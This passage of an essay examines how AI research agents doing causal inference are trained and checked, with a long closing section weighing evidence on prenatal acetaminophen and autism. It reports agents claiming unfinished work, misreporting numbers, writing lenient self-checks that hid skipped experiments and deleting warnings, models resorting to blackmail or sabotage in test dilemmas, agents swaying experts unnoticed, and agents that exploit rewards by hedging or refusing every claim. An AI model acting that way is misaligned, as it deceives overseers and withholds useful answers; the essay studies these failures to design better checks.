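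Another weakness of published trials is that the agent may already know the result. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test for this leakage using the job-training data, whose well-known experimental answer is $1,794. The researchers resampled the records, renamed the columns and shifted the trainees' earnings, which moved the true effect by up to twice its original size in either direction. An agent that recites $1,794 is then wrong. Developers could use the same method to turn one data set into many training questions, but all of them would contain the same confounding. Trials that haven't yet reported results avoid the leakage problem, but developers would have to wait for those results before training on them.

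Agents also need training questions whose correct answer is that the data do not identify the effect. Giving this answer is different from admitting ignorance, because an agent can be certain of it. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 fitted a positive effect, no effect and a negative effect equally well, so the data did not determine the sign. An agent should earn a full point for saying so, and lose points for saying so about an effect that the data do identify.

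Given a causal diagram, software can often work out whether an effect is identified, so these questions take little work to write and grade. But the answer may be wrong if the diagram is wrong, and real data rarely come with a diagram. The agent may also learn a shortcut if every unanswerable story mentions a variable that nobody recorded, as the irrigation story did. It can then search for that sentence instead of checking what else might be missing.

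### Does the training transfer?

A model trained to reason about causes can easily learn the wording of the questions instead, as an early attempt by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) shows. Their paper, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced Corr2Cause, a data set of more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists which of up to six variables (A, B, C and so on) are correlated and which are independent. The model has to decide whether a causal statement, such as "A directly causes B", must then be true.

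GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 without training on the task, and uniform random guessing scored 20. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements it finds. After fine-tuning, the best model, a version of RoBERTa-Large, reached 94.7. When Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, its score fell to 67.9, and GPT2-Large's fell from 94.3 to 32.0. When they paraphrased the causal statements instead, the RoBERTa model's score fell to 55.5.

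More recent training has worked better. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) compared two ways of training a 14-billion-parameter model, using 3,500 causal problems with checkable numerical answers from their CauGym collection. One was imitation of worked solutions, and the other was reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its final answer is right. The original model solved 27.2% of a standard set of problems, and a brief warm-up on worked solutions raised this to 51.0%. From there, further imitation raised the score to 70.2%, and the best reinforcement learning method raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%.

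When they also reworded the problems and removed the line that named the type of effect to calculate, the imitation-trained model lost 30.7 percentage points, while the two reinforcement methods lost 3.2 on average. Training on varied problems helped too. Some had variables with meaningless four-letter names, or causal links that made no sense in real life. On questions that required adjusting for a confounder, the best method scored 86.5% after training on the full mix but 76.3% after training only on problems with meaningful names.

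Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, likewise found that models trained with reinforcement learning handled new types of causal question better than models trained to imitate answers, but only when the models had at least 7 billion parameters. Their 3-billion-parameter model reasoned too poorly before this training to benefit from it.

These results are about calculating an effect when the causal structure is known or has no hidden variables. Corr2Cause and CauGym both state that there are no unmentioned variables, and Lu and colleagues supply the complete causal model, so residual confounding can't occur. CauGym includes a test with missing information, on which the best method scored 86.5%, up from 51.9% after the warm-up, but the missing information is a probability needed for the calculation, not a common cause. The prompt also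 specifies what to answer if information is missing, and every question in the test lacks some, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, prove that supervised fine-tuning and preference training cannot reliably teach a model to distinguish causal diagrams with nearly identical descriptions. The proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations, and it does not cover the reinforcement methods that did best in CauGym. They instead ask a model many simple questions about what would change if someone intervened on a variable, then combine the answers with Bayes' rule. But nobody carries out the interventions, so if the data fit several diagrams, the model's answers add no evidence.

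### Teaching the reasons

Rewarding an agent for correct conclusions doesn't ensure that it reached them for the reasons it gives. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at different points. On tasks where the answers hardly depended on the reasoning, training without it improved accuracy about as much as training with it. A research agent could similarly learn to write a paragraph about confounding that doesn't affect its conclusion.

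Anthropic's work on a different problem suggests that training on explanations can help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal through misconduct such as blackmail or sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4 engaged in misconduct in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's behaviour in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

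The most efficient training data looked much less like the test and consisted of users asking for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI giving a thoughtful answer. These examples lowered misconduct as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on test-like examples can improve the test score without fixing the wider problem, so Kutasov and colleagues recommend tracking tests that differ from the training data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values depending on the text they were trained on beforehand about how they should behave.

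None of these experiments involved causal claims. If the lesson carries over, an agent would learn more from explanations of why smoking confounds comparisons between people who drink coffee and people who don't than from correct verdicts alone. The equivalent of the advice data would be conversations in which the agent helps a researcher whose draft claims too much. But such examples can't make up for a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage cheating.

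Agents can also mislead by hiding how they arrived at a finding, for example by fitting 100 statistical models and reporting one. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried rewarding disclosure with a method called confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of any shortcuts it took or instructions it broke. The reward for this account depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the main answer. The model often admitted faults it had concealed in its main answer, and training improved this modestly. The method suits research agents because a grader can compare the account with the log of the analysis, but a confession can't reveal a confounder the agent never considered.

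### Agents that hedge everything

Penalties for overstatement can produce an agent that adds "residual confounding may remain" to every finding. That sentence is true of almost any observational study, so it doesn't help a reader distinguish the evidence on smoking and lung cancer from the evidence on coffee and lung cancer. If a correct causal claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, an agent that is right 80% of the time averages −1 per claim (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), which is worse than the 0 it would score by never making a causal claim.

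An agent can score well on an unbalanced test by rejecting every causal claim. In the Corr2Cause test, a model that always answers "no" is right 84.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for GPT-4. Roy and Parbhoo's larger version has no true statements, so always answering "no" would earn full marks. Training can reward similar behavior. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a training mix in which about 60% of the questions are unanswerable. If the reward were plain accuracy, an agent could get about 60% by always abstaining. Developers can prevent this by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately and averaging the scores, which gives an agent that always abstains 50%, the same as one that never does.

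The Brier score also favours an agent that can tell strong findings from weak ones. Suppose again that trials confirm 60% of findings. An agent that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another agent divides the findings into two equal groups, states 90% for one and 30% for the other, and is right about both rates. It scores

$$\tfrac12(0.9\times0.1)+\tfrac12(0.3\times0.7)=0.15$$

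Both agents are honest, but only the second tells the reader which findings to rely on.

Ordinary hedging does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested language models on general questions and found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If one picks a wrong answer and a right answer at random and guesses that the less certain-sounding one is wrong, the guess is correct 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

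Developers can discourage stock caveats by training agents on versions of a question that differ in one decisive detail. In the earlier example of training, job level and pay, the firm could have recorded job levels before the training in one version and after it in another, which changes the answer. A third version could omit the timing, in which case the agent should ask for it. If the agent earns points only when it gets every version right, it can't succeed by repeating the same caveat.

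A grader can also reward the content of a caveat. "Confounding may remain" would earn nothing, but an agent would earn points for naming a confounder and the direction of the bias, as in "The cohorts recorded smoking only roughly, and heavier smokers drink more coffee, so the estimate is probably too high." In a simulation, the grader can check both. It should subtract points for wrong suggestions, because otherwise an agent could list every variable it can think of, much as older models labelled most of the candidates in the heart-attack trial as confounders. Some training questions should come from well-run randomised trials, where blaming the result on unrecorded confounders is a mistake and should lose the agent points.

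## How should an agent's causal report be checked?

Suppose that a school district offers free online tutoring in maths, and 2,000 of its 10,000 pupils sign up. A year later, the district gives an agent its records and asks whether the tutoring worked. The agent writes:

"Tutoring raises maths scores by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.29). The result is robust across specifications. The district should offer tutoring to every pupil."

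In this invented case, the true effect is only 0.05. Parents who help with schoolwork are more likely to sign their children up, and their unrecorded help adds 0.10 to the gap between the two groups. The other 0.09 comes from a choice the agent made. A reviewer can look for such problems before the agent sees the data, while it works and after it finishes.

### Before the agent sees the data

The district should first write down the estimand, a causal diagram, a list of covariates and a decision rule. The estimand might be the average effect of signing up on the next year's maths score among pupils who signed up. In the diagram, earlier scores and family income affect both sign-up and later scores, so they go on the covariate list. The list leaves out time spent on maths homework, because tutoring may change it. The diagram should also include causes the district did not record, such as parents'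 help. The rule might be to claim an effect only if the interval excludes zero and the same analysis finds no difference in spelling, which maths tutoring cannot improve.

Comparing the report with this plan shows that the agent changed the estimand. It compared the 1,000 pupils who completed at least ten sessions with the pupils who never signed up, and pupils who persist tend to be more motivated. With all 2,000 included, the estimate falls to 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18). The plan can't remove the bias from parents' help, but readers can see the risk in the diagram. If the district had forgotten parents' help too, the agent could have followed the plan perfectly without anyone noticing the bias.

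Someone other than the agent should apply the decision rule. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment on immigration, most of the Claude Code runs whose plans contained a rule still ended in supportive verdicts.

### During the analysis

The agent should keep a log of every model it fits, including those it discards. In the example, the log lists 60 models with estimates from 0.08 to 0.24, and the agent reported the highest. Because all 60 models omit parents' help, readers can't learn its effect from the log, and the agent could truthfully write that the result was robust.

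Software can also check individual steps as the agent takes them. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested a system of this kind, RADAR, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. RADAR made 289 silent errors, which are plausible but wrong answers given without warning, while an earlier agent that repeatedly verified its own work made 405. RADAR also left fewer tasks unanswered (24 instead of 84), so it did not reduce errors by giving up more often. But it still made silent errors on 27% of the tasks.

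### After the analysis

As a negative control, the district reruns the planned analysis with spelling scores as the outcome, since maths tutoring should not affect them. Pupils who signed up for maths tutoring score 0.10 higher in spelling (0.07 to 0.13), so the two groups evidently differ in a way the covariates miss. Subtracting 0.10 from the maths estimate of 0.15 gives the true effect, 0.05, but only because parents' help improves both subjects equally in this example. A confounder that affects only maths, such as a liking for the subject, would not show up in the spelling scores.

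**Sensitivity analysis.** To reduce the estimate of 0.15 to zero, a hidden confounder would have to explain about 8% of the remaining variance in both sign-up and maths scores. Suppose that parents' education, which the district did record, explains 2% of that variance in sign-up and 3% in maths scores. A hidden confounder of the same strength would lower the estimate only to 0.11. This comparison understates the bias from parents' help, which is a stronger confounder than their education in this example.

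The district can test the agent on data for which it knows the answer. For example, it could shuffle the sign-up records among pupils with similar covariates, so that "tutoring" has no effect. An agent that fits 60 models and reports the highest estimate will often find an effect anyway. If the 60 estimates were independent, at least one would be significantly positive 78% of the time. Real models overlap, so the actual rate would be lower, but still well above the 2.5% expected from a single model. Shuffling also breaks the link between sign-up and parents' help, so an agent can pass this test and still be wrong about the real data.

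The district could also hide a known confounder by deleting last year's maths scores from the data. A good agent would point out that the groups may have differed in ability from the start and make a weaker claim. Passing this test shows that the agent notices a standard omission, but it might still miss a less obvious one, such as parents' help.

**Sentence check.** Finally, a reviewer compares each sentence of the report with the design behind it. "Raises" requires the groups to be alike apart from the tutoring, which the spelling result contradicts. "Robust" means only that 60 models with the same missing variable gave positive estimates. "Every pupil" goes beyond the data, because all the tutored pupils were volunteers. A more accurate version would be:

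"Pupils who signed up for tutoring scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who did not. They also scored 0.10 higher in spelling, so much of the difference probably comes from their families rather than the tutoring."

This check covers only the wording. If the agent had written that completing ten sessions "is associated with" scores 0.24 higher, the sentence would have passed, even though the district asked a different question.

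### Netflix's agent

Netflix automates many of these checks in oci-agent, an open-source program released in June 2026 that it has since used for more than 100 analyses a month. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* describes how the program divides the work. A data scientist writes the plan, which names the exposure, the outcome and the likely confounders. A language model called the actor turns the plan into settings for a ready-made notebook and runs it. Another, called the critic, reads the results, points out problems and suggests changes for another run. According to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, the critic rates each analysis as not satisfactory, satisfactory with caveats or fully satisfactory.

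The notebook is a template that calls established statistical libraries, so the model doesn't have to write its own estimator. It tests whether each covariate's averages in the exposed and unexposed groups are within 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and whether each person's estimated probability of exposure is between 0.1 and 0.9. If too many people fall outside that probability range, the agent drops them, and the critic must state that the estimate now applies only to the people who remain.

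People still decide which covariates to adjust for, whether an effect is large enough to matter and whether an estimate is stable enough to show decision-makers. They can open the notebook and rerun it to see where a number came from.

Netflix wanted to know whether trying a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from the plan alone, ran a linear regression and wrote a polished report. When the same model ran in oci-agent, its estimate was a quarter as large. The critic had flagged that most subscribers had a tiny estimated probability of trying the new offering, and that the analysis had failed a placebo test.

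The smaller estimate is more cautious, but nobody knows the true effect. Part of the gap may arise because dropping people changes which people the estimated effect applies to. The failed placebo test suggests that early adopters differ from other subscribers in unrecorded ways, and dropping people based on recorded covariates may not fix that.

Netflix also tested oci-agent on 231 simulated data sets from a 2016 competition. For the effect among exposed people, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These data often can't determine the average effect over everyone. For that effect, the critic approved 192 estimates and rejected 39, and the approved ones were significantly more accurate. On ten of the data sets, Netflix compared oci-agent with the same model working from only a prompt and a small sample of the data. The model alone made up answers unrelated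 to the truth, while oci-agent recovered the true effect in nine cases. The competition's data sets contain every confounder, so these results don't show how well the agent handles residual confounding.

The job-training data provide a harder test. Netflix disguised the data so that the model could not recall the famous answer. The median error was 19% with the larger survey as the comparison group and 52% with the smaller one. The critic refused to certify the estimates from the smaller survey in 19 of 20 runs, because too few of the surveyed men resembled the trainees. It was right to refuse, but it could detect that problem from the recorded covariates. Those covariates can't reveal the unrecorded differences that Imbens and Xu found with both surveys, so even the 19% error may be partly due to luck.

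### A trial with fifty experts

Netflix relies on a person to judge the agent's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of how independent such judgments are. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse observational data for a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. About 40% of the cooperative's members had enrolled in a voluntary advisory service. The board, which had not defined productivity, wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and to end it otherwise.

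Each participant had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method | Compare farms and adjust for their differences | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
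| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden prompt instructed the agent to argue for its side honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

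On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. So an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

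Each of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's leaning on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

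Participants mostly remembered their choices correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation reflected their own thinking more than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking analysts to describe the AI's role is therefore a poor way to check its influence.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake on any single decision. The agent also seems to have helped with the technical work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the rate of serious flaws in method or code at 6% with the agent and 55% without it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

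But the comparison of error rates is itself observational. According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), the 11 recruits who worked without the agent had chosen to do so. They may have differed in skill or effort from those who used it. Although 55% of 11 is only six people, chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. But the trial did not randomise who had an agent, so we can't tell how much of the gap the agent caused.

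The trial has other limits. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The task was fictional and took about an hour, so participants had less reason to resist the agent than if their own reputation or money had been at stake. The results also don't show which participants found the agent's arguments persuasive and which simply went along with them.

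Because the hidden prompt told every agent to take a side, the trial doesn't measure how strongly an ordinary agent would lean. But ordinary agents do have leanings. Gao and Xiao found that two Claude models preferred different measures of market efficiency. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that if many teams use the same model, its preferences could create a false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

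They propose that agents present the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also call for ways to measure deference and help experts recognise it. Turner suggests instructing the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, since participants who already had a view often abandoned it. If analysts have to record their choice and reason before consulting the agent, a later reader can at least see whether the choice changed.

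### What reviewers of finished papers miss

A reviewer who receives only the finished paper has even less to go on. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-up studies on topics including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists, nearly all from American national laboratories, proposed these follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each had to meet. The agents attempted all 15, with the original code and data and no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting papers together with their code and logs.

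None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions on integrity. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Missing one integrity condition was enough to fail a paper, but requiring only 90% of them would have raised the number of passes only from 21 to 31. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, so its lead deserves some caution.

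Someone who reads only the paper can't see most of these defects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors tried to identify AI-written papers with hidden flaws in their methods. They were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the records of the work.

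Auditors can still overlook evidence in those records. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), six AI auditors examined a report with a coverage figure inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In another case, an agent had deleted a warning that it had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data, and all three auditors missed the deletion. A log therefore needs an index that links each claim in the report to the output behind it.

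Agents often check their own work too leniently. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found this problem in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a completion check based on that schedule instead of the original plan, and the check reported that all 41 runs were complete. Someone comparing the results with the plan would have seen that the four experiments were missing.

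*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on cases where the right decision is to stop because the data do not support the next step. Experts read 32 reports from runs where an agent handled such a case wrongly, and in 17 of them the agent asserted something the task ruled out. Three language models graded the same reports and agreed with the experts only moderately, so AI graders cannot yet fully replace experts.

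Automated checks also raise false alarms. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) had agents look for alternative choices that would change published results. They flagged 55 of 579 findings they had reproduced. A medical expert examined ten of the alternatives that an AI grader had rated most consequential. Two were probably less defensible than the original choices, and seven added only limited qualifications to the papers' conclusions. The flags are useful as a shortlist for expert review, but they do not establish that a finding is wrong.

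Even a perfect integrity audit would not remove confounding. The tutoring agent could have run every model it described and copied every number correctly, and its estimate would still have included the effect of parents' help.

### How much to leave to the agent

Researchers disagree about how much of a causal analysis an agent should do by itself. In 2025, Xingyu Wu and colleagues argued that language models should play no part in deciding whether one variable causes another or in which direction. They would use a model to guide the search for a causal diagram that fits the data, but a statistical algorithm would decide every arrow in the diagram. In their view, a model trained to predict text learns which words occur together, and causal judgments can't be based on that.

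The newest models have weakened this argument, as GPT-6 Astra's high score on *CausalDS* shows. Statistical algorithms aren't a neutral check either, since they rely on assumptions such as faithfulness. But Wu and colleagues are right to distrust causal arrows that come from a model's general knowledge. That knowledge may include the fact that parents usually influence schoolwork, but not how this district advertised its tutoring or who heard about it.

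Others would let agents run analyses while people keep the final decision. Gao and Xiao suggest that journals could use agents to reproduce a paper's main estimates and show referees the few choices that change its conclusion. Referees and authors would then decide whether the alternatives make sense. Gao and Xiao admit that they tested too few papers (ten) to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. Netflix divides the work similarly. According to Netflix's paper, Anthropic also requires a person to certify any analysis that goes to its leadership.

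Habibdoust and Song (2026), in *TrialCalibre*, propose automating the whole process with a team of agents. The agents would first emulate a randomised trial whose result is known and measure how far their estimate differs from the trial's result. They would then use that error to correct an estimate for a new use of the drug. The design has no results yet. It also assumes that the bias is similar in both uses, which may be false if doctors choose patients differently for each.

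Anthropic's trial supports parts of both positions. Experts with an agent made fewer serious errors, which favours letting agents do the calculations. But the experts also adopted most of the agent's judgments, so human approval of the finished report is weak protection. People have more control if they settle the estimand and the causal assumptions before they see the agent's analysis, and if a reviewer who has not worked with the agent compares the report with that plan. Full automation is hardest to justify where no trial exists to calibrate against, as in the school district, where someone still has to ask which families signed up and why.

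## What should an agent say when the question is sensitive or the stakes are high?

If an agent overstates the benefit of tutoring, a school district wastes money. A pregnant woman may leave a high fever untreated if the agent overstates the danger of a common medicine, or take a medicine that harms her child if the agent understates the danger. Acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold in America as Tylenol) is a good test case because trials in pregnancy are mostly infeasible and nearly all the human evidence is observational.

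### Acetaminophen and autism

In September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women against taking acetaminophen, citing a risk of autism (Dolan, 2026, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*). Official documents from the day of the announcement, 22 September, differed in the strength of their claims. Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in a letter to doctors that use in pregnancy "may be associated with" autism and ADHD, and that "a causal relationship has not been established" (*FDA Addresses Acetaminophen Controversy*, 2025). The *Autism Announcement Fact Sheet* from HHS, the federal health department, stated that chronic use "may cause long-term neurological effects" in children. The White House's *FACT* (2025) repeated the causal claim without the word "chronic".

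The government cited two American cohorts. In the Boston Birth Cohort, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, researchers measured acetaminophen and its breakdown products in umbilical cord plasma at birth. Children with higher levels were more likely to have autism and ADHD. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* reports that their odds of ADHD were 2.25 to 2.86 times as high. A blood test avoids errors of memory, but acetaminophen leaves the body within about a day, so cord plasma mostly shows what a woman took around delivery.

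The other cohort was the Nurses' Health Study II, and the relevant analysis was of ADHD, not autism. It used mothers' use of the drug years before or after pregnancy as a negative control, and found that only use around the time of pregnancy was associated with ADHD in the child. That counts against confounding by a mother's permanent traits, but it doesn't exclude confounding by whatever made her take the drug while pregnant, such as an infection.

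The largest study suggests otherwise. In 2024 Viktor Ahlqvist, Brian Lee and colleagues reported on nearly 2.5 million Swedish children. By the age of ten, 1.53% of those whose mothers had taken acetaminophen during pregnancy had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08), or about 9 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. When they compared siblings, the hazard ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

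A ratio of 1.05 has an E-value of only 1.28, so a weak confounder could produce it. Genes are an obvious candidate. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol* cites a study in which mothers whose genetic score for ADHD was one standard deviation higher had 11% higher odds of taking acetaminophen late in pregnancy.

### Objections to the sibling comparison

Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025) doubt the sibling results for several reasons in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, a review that appeared shortly before the announcement. One reason is that the comparison gives more weight to confounders that siblings don't share. This is true, but the most obvious such confounders are fever and infection, which would make the drug look harmful, so they can't explain why the association disappeared.

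Their point about measurement is better. Only 7.5% of the Swedish mothers had a record of taking acetaminophen, while about half of pregnant women worldwide take it. If half of the Swedish mothers did too, the records missed 85% of users, and about 46% of the "unexposed" children were exposed. A true risk ratio of 1.10 would show up as 1.05. The ratio shrinks more in sibling comparisons, because a woman who takes the drug in one pregnancy probably takes it in others. If 70% of the supposedly unexposed siblings had been exposed (an invented figure), a true ratio of 1.10 would show up as 1.03.

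The Swedish interval for siblings includes 1.03, so the study can't exclude a small effect. But on the same assumptions its upper limit of 1.04 corresponds to a true ratio of about 1.15, far below the ratios from the Boston cohort. (The calculation treats all users alike. Heavy users might face a greater risk.)

Prada and colleagues also argue that comparing siblings removes any biological steps that families share and through which the drug might act. This is less convincing, because the drug's effects in one pregnancy will differ between siblings unless they carry over to the next. Small sample size is a fairer objection. One Norwegian sibling analysis had only 34 pairs in which just one child had long-term exposure, and it found no effect on ADHD. Another analysis from the same cohort, with 134 pairs and different outcomes, found worse development in the exposed children.

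Newer studies have addressed some of this. A Hong Kong study published in June 2026 also compared siblings and found no increase in risk. MIMS's *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring* reports that 43.3% of the study's 708,020 mother-child pairs had a record of exposure, much closer to the worldwide figure.

In a Taiwanese study of over two million births, the association disappeared among siblings overall, but the estimates differed depending on whether the older or the younger child had been exposed. Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD* notes that some showed an increased risk and others a decreased one. Rising diagnosis rates could produce this pattern. If doctors diagnose more children every year, a younger sibling is more likely to get a diagnosis, so the drug will look harmful where the younger child was exposed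 and protective where the older one was. The researchers said their sibling design could not support firm conclusions. Yet the "Key Takeaways" at the top of Drug Topics' *New Study Shows Inconclusive Acetaminophen-ADHD Link During Pregnancy* (2026) present the same results as a sign of family confounding "rather than a clear drug effect".

### Reviews and official positions

Reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of studies. Prada and colleagues counted 27 positive results among 46 studies, found that better studies were more often positive, and advised limiting paracetamol use in pregnancy. In *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (2026), D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues pooled the sibling comparisons and got an odds ratio for autism of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03). Dolan describes a review from October 2026 in which the apparent risks shrank once the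 reviewers set weaker studies aside.

The disagreement is largely about which studies are weak. Prada and colleagues reasonably gave the Swedish study their worst score for measuring exposure. But they also rated its sibling analysis as more vulnerable to confounding than its whole-population analysis, which is hard to accept for a condition as heritable as autism. A count of positive studies is also weak evidence if most of them share a confounder.

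Official advice differs less than the headlines did. The FDA began changing acetaminophen's label but called it reasonable for pregnant women to use the drug "in certain scenarios". The European Union left its guidance unchanged, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA to tweak Tylenol safety label*. HHS had cited a 2021 consensus statement in favour of minimising use, but The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, points out that no professional organisation has endorsed the statement.

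On balance, ordinary use probably has little or no effect on autism. The evidence on heavy use over many weeks is thinner.

### Two answers

Suppose a pregnant woman asks an agent whether Tylenol causes autism. It could answer:

"Yes, taking Tylenol during pregnancy raises the risk of autism. Large studies have confirmed the link, and the risk grows with the dose. You should avoid it."

This is milder than some published claims. Parker, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *The Dangers of Acetaminophen for Neurodevelopment Outweigh Scant Evidence for Long-Term Benefits*, wrote that acetaminophen induces many, if not most, cases of autism in susceptible children, and that this was "without reasonable doubt". A sounder answer would be:

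"Taking acetaminophen during pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. In the largest study, children whose mothers took it were about 5% more likely to be diagnosed with autism, roughly 9 extra cases in 10,000. That difference disappeared when researchers compared siblings, so it probably came from family background. Records of who took the drug are poor, so a small effect is still possible, and we know less about long-term use. A high fever can harm a pregnancy, and ibuprofen and aspirin have known risks for the baby. If you need treatment, acetaminophen is the usual choice, at the lowest dose that works and for the shortest time. You should call your doctor if you have a high fever or need the drug for more than a few days."

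The first answer says "raises" when the evidence shows an association. Its statement that large studies confirmed the link is true of the association but not of a causal effect, and it omits the sibling results. It also doesn't give the size of the risk, so the reader may imagine a large one. The second answer names the likely source of bias and explains why the sibling studies could have missed an effect, so its uncertainty is specific to this question. It also covers the danger of not treating a fever, which the first answer leaves out.

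"Studies prove that Tylenol is safe" would also be an overstatement. D'Antonio and colleagues wrote that the evidence does not indicate a "clinically important increase" in risk. In the university's press release, Jones wrote that taking paracetamol "does not increase the risk", a stronger claim than a confidence interval can support.

### Belief and action

A causal claim can justify caution even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Swedish association is entirely causal, in which case the drug adds 9 autism diagnoses per 10,000 pregnancies. The expected harm of taking it is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 per 10,000. Suppose also that a woman considers enduring a mild headache as bad as 0.3 on this scale, and that the risks of leaving a high fever untreated are equivalent to 5. On these figures, she would avoid the drug for the headache but take it for the fever. All the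 figures are invented except the 9.

| Situation | Expected loss if she takes it | Expected loss if she doesn't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | 0.9 | 0.3 | Don't take it |
| High fever | 0.9 | 5 | Take it |

Avoiding the drug is worthwhile if the probability of a causal effect exceeds the harm of going without it divided by the harm from the effect if it is real. That threshold is 0.3/9, or about 3%, for the headache and 5/9, or about 56%, for the fever. The probability is 10% in both cases, so she should avoid the drug for the headache but take it for the fever, because going without it would do more harm then.

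If an agent tells a pregnant woman that Tylenol "probably" causes autism because autism would be a serious outcome, it counts the stakes twice, once in estimating the probability and again in weighing the decision. She may then refuse the drug even when she has a high fever. In his letter, Makary suggested minimising use for routine low-grade fevers, when going without the drug carries fairly little risk. Advice to avoid it altogether also covers cases where going without it is dangerous. The CIDRAP report *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD* quotes the Hong Kong researchers' warning that alternatives such as opioids "carry well-documented risks".

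### Differences between groups

Questions about race, sex or national origin are also sensitive because a mistaken causal claim can harm millions of people who had no part in the study. Confounding is especially hard to remove in these studies because two families with the same income may differ greatly in wealth, neighbourhood and schooling, and a survey may record only the income.

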